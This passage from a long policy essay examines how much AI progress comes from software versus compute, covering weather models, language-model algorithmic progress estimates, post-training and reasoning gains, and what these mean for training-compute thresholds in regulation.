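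Most of the computing now happens in training. Colfescu and colleagues estimate that GraphCast used about 2,900 kilowatt-hours in training and uses 0.0011 kilowatt-hours for each five-day forecast. At four forecasts a day, a year of forecasting uses 1.6 kilowatt-hours, so training makes up more than 99% of the first year's total. These figures are reconstructed from published running times because no developer has published measured energy use. Even with training included, learned models seem to use much less energy than physics models. *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026), cited by Colfescu and colleagues, estimates that learned models use between 21 and 1,273 times less energy over a year than a physics model.

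The switch to learned forecasting, though apparently a win for software, depended on earlier investment in simulation. The past weather records used in training come from physics models combined with observations, and ECMWF still uses physics-based methods to determine the starting conditions for each learned forecast. In climate modeling, *HiRO-ACE* (2025) reports that training two neural networks took about 1% of the energy used by the simulation that produced their training data. Physics models also remain in use for fine detail. The Royal Meteorological Institute of Belgium notes that ECMWF's learned ensemble has a resolution of 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics version.

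Better methods have since also reduced the computing needed for training. *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) describes a model with a simple, standard network design that trained in less than 12 days on one Nvidia H200 chip, or three days on four. Its accuracy was close to that of GenCast, a leading Google DeepMind model that took about 16 times as much computing to train. But GenCast's grid has 36 times as many points, so part of the saving comes from U-Cast's coarser grid. The model in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it uses the finer grid, and it took about a tenth of GenCast's training compute. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes a model trained on two chips. Its error score for temperatures near the ground was 2% worse than GenCast's for forecasts ten days ahead and 29% worse for one day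 ahead.

Premise 2 therefore fits weather forecasting better now than it did in the decades of ever larger supercomputers. A training threshold would not have covered the field in either period. The physics models had no training run to count, however large the computers they ran on. Learned models are trained, but even FourCastNet 3, an Nvidia model trained on up to 1,024 H100 chips at once, took only about 9 × 10^22 operations if its chips ran at 30% of their top speed, which is less than 1% of the EU's threshold. A chip shortage would have hurt the physics forecasters every day, whereas a center with a trained model can produce its forecasts on one chip.

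## Training language models on text

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token of a text, much as a learned weather model predicts the next state of the atmosphere. Language models come in many sizes, so they are a good test of the part of premise 2 about smaller systems. There is also more evidence about them than about any of the narrow fields, although researchers disagree about how to interpret the measurements.

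Most of these measurements use loss, which is low when a model predicts text well. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each next token in a test text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 means a perplexity of about 20, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is never fully predictable.

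### A halving every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate of how fast pretraining methods improve. They collected test results for more than 400 language models and found enough information on 231 of them, covering 2012 to 2023. They then adapted the approach that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image recognition and fitted a formula of this kind:

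loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

A model's effective parameters are its actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate each year, and effective data is defined the same way. The two growth rates measure the pace of software progress. Effective compute depends on the product of effective parameters and effective data, so if better methods doubled the first every 24 months and the second every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

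The fitted doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Developers' actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so hardware accounts for 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. But the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one.

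The paper also uses Shapley values to divide the credit for lower perplexity between pairs of models. The oldest design in the comparison is the recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a text one token at a time. The LSTM is an improved RNN, and Gopher is a large transformer from Google DeepMind.

| From | To | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
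| RNN (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| RNN (2012) | Gopher (2021) | 78% | 22% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

The share due to methods fell over time, as it did in image recognition. Ho and colleagues doubt that innovation slowed, because they found no drop in the rate of algorithmic progress after 2018. They think it more likely that developers began to spend much more on compute.

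### Developers choose their compute

The formula wrongly assumes that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes improvements in compute efficiency about equally to progress that all developers share and to methods specific to one firm.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers can test their methods in small experiments before they decide how much compute and data to use, so the quality of their methods may influence the scale of their training. A statistical fit then cannot separate the effects of the two. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to data, and the estimate of software progress is too low. If good methods let a developer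 lead the field with less data, the estimate is too high.

The error could be large. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. The exponent β, which describes how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Because the estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and methods would have improved more slowly than chips.

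Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data, but Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later described the objection in Epoch AI's newsletter as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". To address the problem, Whitfill suggests experiments in which the researcher, not the developer, chooses the methods and the compute.

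### Taking a modern model apart

Hans Gundlach and colleagues take this experimental approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first ran ablations, in which they replaced one component of a small modern transformer with an older or alternative version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the components made little difference:

- A newer activation function, the simple calculation that each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a gain of 1.17.
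- A newer way of representing the order of the tokens gave 1.44.
- Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, gave 1.87.
- A newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67.
- Different schedules for the size of the adjustments changed the result by less than 5%.

The gains were also smaller in combination. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, suggests that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but in a direct comparison it was 7.9 times as efficient. For the changes made since the first transformers, the separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured gain was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components work best with others of their own generation, so an old component does more damage in a modern model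 than in the model it came from. If so, multiplying separately measured improvements exaggerates progress.

Even with published estimates for improvements that the experiments did not test (about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens), the total at this scale is about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

### Transformers and LSTMs at different scales

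Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains in methods whose advantage grows with compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

loss = 1.9 + A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α determines how fast the rest falls as compute grows, and it was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The gap between the designs therefore widens with scale. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. At the compute levels of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the fitted curves put the advantage at about 77. (The gains of 6.3 and 26 that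 Epoch AI quotes come from the paper's first version.)

An early transformer, without the later components, had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. So the later changes seem to give roughly the same small gain at every scale.

Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. Scale-dependence may explain part of the difference. Their formula assumes that software improves over time, but the largest training runs also grew over the same period. If the transformer's advantage increased as those runs grew, the formula would have counted much of that increase as new progress.

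The other scale-dependent improvement is a better balance between model size and the amount of training text for a given amount of compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 10 times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for 10 times the compute, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to demonstrate it.

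At small scales the two rules give similar results. The formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies almost no gain at 10^19 operations, a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. This may be one reason the mistake lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it took many expensive runs. A developer confined to small experiments could easily have missed it.

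### A reconstructed gain of 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and multiplied the gains together.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later components and mixture-of-experts designs | 2.6 | 12% |
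| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. If this is right, most of the measured progress came from two discoveries whose benefits grew as developers bought more compute, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. The true gap may be larger, because the 22,000 covers nine years and the reconstruction covers eleven. A halving every eight months would give a gain of about 90,000 over eleven years, more than 25 times the reconstructed total.

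The total of 3,360 depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and by the usual formula its training took around 2 × 10^17 operations, so the curves have to hold over a further 65,000-fold increase in compute. Over that range, a small error in an exponent has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the results at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They ran no experiments on training data, and they found little published work on how best to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

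The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in all of these variations, although the total gain varied more than their share of it. In the first version of the paper, which extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2025, their share was 91%, according to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group that did the research. Other researchers have found a similar difference between transformers and LSTMs in models of speech. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some of the most important methods bring larger gains at larger scales, but the exact size of the gain in 2023 is little more than a guess.

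### One series of models, two rates of progress

Scale-dependence causes a problem for any statement of the form "methods improve by so much a year". Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer each year, always with the same method and always with more compute. One can measure the efficiency of these models against an LSTM or against an ordinary dense transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while the advantage over the dense transformer would stay at 2. If the first model is 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, the series looks like this:

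| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 163 | 2 |
| 3 | 266 | 2 |
| 4 | 433 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. The figures in the first column grow because an LSTM would fall further behind at each larger scale, even though the developer has discovered nothing since the first year. If the developer's compute stopped growing, these figures would stop growing too.

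The second column is more useful for judging whether someone could now build an existing model with less compute. A competitor who already uses transformers gains nothing from the widening gap between transformers and LSTMs, so fast progress measured from an old method does not imply that the compute needed to reproduce today's models is falling equally fast.

The rate of exactly zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts designs give the same twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, sevenfold at 10^22 operations and twentyfold at 10^20. In both, the gain grew with compute. With gains like these, the second column would rise too, but again only because the developer used more compute each year.

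*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of this effect. This explanation is plausible for data that run from RNNs to large transformers, but it can't explain fast progress in studies that compare only transformers.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

One such study is Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used test scores instead of loss. Benchmarks usually become too easy within a year or two, which makes long comparisons difficult. The study therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale:

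score = S(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

S is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the image recognition formula. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place even two models with no benchmark in common on one scale.

Finding the rate of software progress takes two more steps. The first is to measure how much capability rises with compute inside a family of models that share the same methods and data. This goes some way toward meeting Whitfill's objection, because the methods do not vary within a family. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168 capability units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The second step is to measure how much capability rose each year at a fixed amount of compute, which was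 0.297 units. The yearly gain is then

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6,

so the compute needed for a given capability fell to about a sixth each year, a halving every four and a half months.

This estimate of a 6-fold gain each year is even higher than the 2024 estimate, but its range runs from no progress to a 50-fold gain. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a central estimate of 4-fold a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20-fold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does not explain the difference. The method also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test whether they vary. Benchmark scores include improvements from reinforcement learning and other later training, so the 6-fold figure is not an estimate for pretraining alone.

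Benchmark scores also respond to something that Gundlach and colleagues held constant, which is the quality of the training text.

### Better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better data explained most of what researchers called algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this claim. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published method for building and training a model and one public collection of text, and trained models with different combinations of the two. The oldest combination was GPT-2's method with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest was the method of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, with UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for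 quality.

Loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different texts, so Patel and Han used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At 10^19 operations, six years of improvements in data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and those in model design gave 3.7. Measured on a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

As in the ablations, the combined gain was much smaller than the product of the two separate gains. They would multiply to 44, but the newest method and the newest data together improved efficiency by only about 15 times in six years, or 1.57 times a year. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance halves about every 18 months, less than half the pace that Ho and colleagues found.

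Patel and Han list several reasons why the frontier may look different. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a great deal from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Some design changes are most valuable in very large runs because they keep training stable over many chips or make long texts practical to process, which lets a developer use amounts of compute that would otherwise have been useless. An experiment at 10^19 operations captures little or none of that benefit. The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse on these general questions than models trained on the older OpenWebText, but they might have done better on tests of law or programming.

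Better data counts as software here, but it can take a lot of compute to produce. Developers increasingly use existing models to write or select training text, and a figure such as 12.0 does not include the compute used to run those models.

### The frontier in 2026

None of these experiments covers the largest recent models. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining results of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time.

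A curve of loss against time can't show how much of the improvement came from hardware, because larger runs, better methods and better data all lower the loss. Separating them would require knowing each model's training compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) also reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used modest training compute, which hints that software matters a good deal at Anthropic.

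### What smaller developers gain

The experiments give more similar results for small models than for large ones. Patel and Han's joint figure implies that the compute needed halves every 18 months at 10^19 operations. Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate the gain between 2017 and 2025 if developers had stayed at 10^18 operations. It would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, which is a halving every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so a small developer who had already made that switch would have gained far less.

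A real example gives a similar rate. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough guess at the breakdown: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fuller use of the chips and 8 from better data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations needed. By this breakdown, they reduce it by a factor of 40 together, which means it halved about every 16 months.

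Gundlach and colleagues go further and suggest that, at 10^16 operations, ten years of better algorithms gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from Moore's law. That comparison leaves out data and tokenizers. Including their own rough allowances for both would raise the gain to nearly 100-fold and put software ahead of chips again.

For a developer with a small, fixed budget, premise 2 therefore seems right about the source of progress. Cheaper chips provide about 30% more computation per dollar each year, while better methods and data add 57% by Patel and Han's figure. Measured in logarithms, software accounts for a little over 60% of the combined growth. At the frontier, where training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, software's share is below half even if methods improve threefold a year.

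But the evidence suggests that algorithms benefit large developers more than small ones, contrary to the premise. If the most important methods help more at larger scales, developers with the most compute gain the most from each discovery, and small developers gain less than the headline rates imply. A compute threshold would then also go out of date more slowly. If the compute needed halved every 18 months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would still take 4 × 10^25 in two years, about three times as much as if it halved every eight months. Forethought argues that a limit on the size of training runs would likewise remain effective for longer.

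The slower rate comes from models far smaller than any that a threshold covers, so regulators can't simply adopt it. Small developers can also get some of the benefit of large-scale training through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Distillation works only after someone has trained the larger model.

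## Reasoning models and gains made after pretraining

After pretraining, a language model can continue a text but is poor at doing what a user asks. Developers make it useful through post-training and can improve it further by changing how they run it. Some of these gains are large and add very little to training compute, so they are a hard test of premise 1, that frontier capability needs very large training runs. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 newsletter post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind policy writers.

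### What developers add after pretraining

The developer usually starts with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of people following instructions. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and uses its scores to adjust the first model. Both steps count toward training compute but usually add little to it.

The next step is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a math problem or programming task, a program checks which ones succeed, and training makes the reasoning behind the successes more likely. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding software company Cursor, describes how the company creates some of its tasks. An AI agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's tests show whether it works. The compute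 used for reinforcement learning is also training compute, although much of it goes into running the model to produce attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the score of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from 10% to 71% on a competition math test. It took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining R1-Zero's base model, the model before post-training.

This training also teaches a model to use longer reasoning at run time. Before answering, the model writes a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, find an error and start again. A developer can also have the model write many solutions and select one. Both methods use additional inference compute for every question.

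Tools let a model search the web, run code or look up files. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, carries out these actions and returns the results as text. Teaching a model to use a tool may take some training compute, but using the tool adds only to the compute needed to run the model.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match a large "teacher" model's answers or its probabilities for each next token. Training the teacher, running it and training the student all use compute, but the usual figure for the student's compute includes only the student's training. Meta made its smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling a much larger one called Behemoth. Distillation also saves compute whenever people use the student, because it takes less compute to run than the teacher.

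### Estimates from 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 examples of such methods and estimated the compute-equivalent gain of most of them. The paper included no new experiments, and the published results it drew on often gave only a lower limit on the gain.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and math. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so on those tests the tools helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute.

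| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
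| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods gave a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000. Many more organizations can afford that than can afford to pretrain a frontier model.

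These gains are mostly narrower than those from a larger training run. The figure of 3,900 reflects how badly raw models follow instructions and does not mean that InstructGPT had as much knowledge as a model trained with 3,900 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but found the estimates informative as a group. They also noted that many methods work only once a model is large enough, and that step-by-step reasoning helps larger models more. Like the transformer, some post-training methods are therefore scale-dependent improvements that most benefit developers who already have a large model.

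### From GPT-4o to o1

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Its likely predecessor was GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI thought o1's reasoning training had probably taken less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. It judged that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would barely have changed the scores.

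OpenAI had not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, but figures published since then fit that account. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so two models built on the same base should have about the same loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports, based on Kaplan's figures, that GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but that GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 scores 149 with roughly the same loss. A limit based on pretraining loss would therefore treat all three models the same.

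OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with more compute. Its loss was lower, at about 0.876, but it scored only 137, according to *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on the Japanese site oaoage that draws on the same figures. In January 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had also used GPT-4o's base for the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone had driven 18 months of gains in the company's models.

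Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI (2025) estimated how much additional pretraining compute would match the gain from reasoning training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimated multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

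Ho and Berg thought that the reasoning models had most likely taken less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. If the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples were turned into a reasoning model in the same way, its training compute would rise from 6.3 × 10^24 to at most 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while its effective compute would rise to about 6.3 × 10^25. It would stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but match a model trained with about six times that amount.

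The factor of 10 is a rough average over math and science tests, and several of the assumptions behind it are doubtful. Ho and Berg had few data points and had to guess which models shared a base. They also attributed some of the gains from better pretraining methods to compute, which probably makes their estimate for reasoning too low. A model with 10 times the pretraining compute would also improve at many things that reasoning does not help with. Reasoning models did no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with short, checkable answers, which most benchmarks have, so it may help less in ordinary work.

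The gains have still been broad enough to change the overall trend. After the first reasoning models appeared, the top score on Epoch AI's general capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

### One model, two budgets

A reasoning model benefits from both its extra training and the extra tokens it writes for each answer. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, to its predecessor, and estimated that the training and the extra tokens contributed about equally. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer answers.

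In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this by comparing the two models at the same number of tokens.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share due to longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition math) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

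The 28-point gain on MATH came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about 19 points. The analysis covers one pair of models and assumes that Anthropic built the newer one on the older.

To see the effect on a training threshold, suppose two companies run the same 70-billion-parameter model, and its score rises with output length as in Ord's MATH results. One company allows 1,000 tokens per question, and its copy scores 60%. The other allows 30,000 tokens. Assume also that a million tokens cost $15. Running the model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token.

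| | Short budget | Long budget |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Tokens per question | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Score | 60% | 88% |
| Cost per question | 1.5 cents | 45 cents |
| Inference compute per question | 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP |

A threshold on training compute treats the two copies identically. The longer answer takes less than a billionth of the compute used in training, so compute is little obstacle to someone who needs only a few good answers. But if a company answers 100 million questions a day, long answers use as much compute as the whole training run every 15 days, while short answers take 450 days to use that much. With a fixed number of chips, the company would have to serve fewer people or accept lower scores. Export controls and caps on total computing can therefore restrict the widespread use of long reasoning, which a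 training threshold can't do.

That restriction may weaken with time. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI argued that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so today's expensive answers may soon be cheap. Epoch AI agreed that when a model can solve a task by reasoning for longer, doing so often seems more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of run-time compute.

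### Three problems for compute thresholds

Epoch AI's newsletter post identifies three problems with the usual practice of adding up pretraining and post-training operations and comparing the total with a threshold.

One objection to training-compute thresholds is that a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training. OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, and the software in Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model far better at programming. Neither gain changes the amount of compute used in training. The best reply is that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve closer examination. Evaluators can then test those models with good tools and generous run-time budgets. Training compute is still useful for this purpose because regulators can audit it after training, and Epoch AI still expects new frontier capabilities to come from the developers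 who spend the most. Davidson and colleagues also suggest a safety buffer, in which precautions begin below the dangerous level of capability to allow for later improvements. This reply works only for models above the threshold, since those below it may never be tested.

Developers also use compute that the total leaves out. A student model's total usually excludes the operations used to train and run its teacher model and to build reward models. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, and producing such text took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute budget. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers.

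A regulator can respond by counting more kinds of compute, as the EU does with synthetic data, or by regulating a company according to all the compute it uses. The company's total would include the teachers, the reward models and the experiments. This works well when one company does all the work, but much less well when the teacher is an open-weight model, because the student's developer can use it without having trained it. It is also unclear how much of a teacher's compute should count toward each student if the teacher has trained 20 of them.

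Equal amounts of training compute can still produce very unequal gains. Adding o1's reasoning training to GPT-4o's pretraining raises total training compute by less than a tenth, but it nearly doubled the score on the hardest MATH problems. Caputo observes that when capability came from scaling up pretraining, regulators could roughly predict what a company's next model would be able to do by tracking the chips and energy the company was using. Such predictions are much less reliable when a small amount of extra compute can produce a large improvement.

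### The growing share of reinforcement learning

The main reply is that reinforcement learning was cheap only because it was new. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, at a time when leading developers often spent tens of millions on a pretraining run. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that developers still generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining.

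Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute catches up within about seven months. After that, further tenfold increases require much more total compute. If pretraining uses 1 unit, increasing reasoning training from 0.1 units to 1 raises the total by about 80%, from 1.1 units to 2. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 11.

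Reinforcement learning also extracts little information from each operation. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write many thousands of tokens before it gets any signal of success or failure. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that this cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. If so, developers may need very large amounts of compute to keep improving their models this way, which would appear in the training total. Epoch AI's reply to Ord cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that its efficiency has probably improved since o1 and o3.

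The clearest recent figure on the share of compute used for post-training comes from Cursor. Cursor trained its coding model Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the previous version, on the same pretrained model. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. This is one specialized model of undisclosed size, so the share at OpenAI or Anthropic could be quite different. Outsiders can't infer the share from test scores, because, as Epoch AI has pointed out, some models reason well after very little reinforcement learning.

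Reinforcement learning can take up a larger share of training compute without lifting a model over a regulatory threshold. According to a forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations includes post-training. Reinforcement learning may have become a large part of the training compute for those models, but the total stayed below California's threshold.

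Cursor's later models also bear on the other half of the reply, that reinforcement learning needs a strong and expensive base. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* reports that lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of the reinforcement learning that followed. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, so its progress no longer comes from post-training alone.

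But the company that does the post-training doesn't have to be the one that paid for the base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 by taking Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, pretraining it further on code, and then applying reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Premise 1 therefore holds better for the base model than for the developer. Somebody has to carry out a large training run, but once the weights are public, another company can get close to the frontier in a field such as programming without repeating it. Cursor seems to expect limits to this approach, since it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using 10 times as much total compute.

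## Protein and genome models and the US threshold for biology

Models of proteins and DNA are narrow, and even the largest take far less compute to train than a frontier language model. They test premise 2, that narrow systems improve mainly through better algorithms, in a field where governments worry about misuse. They also test premise 3, because Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biology to try to bring smaller systems under hardware policy.

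### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory takes months to years. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold 2 estimates the shape from the order of the amino acids.

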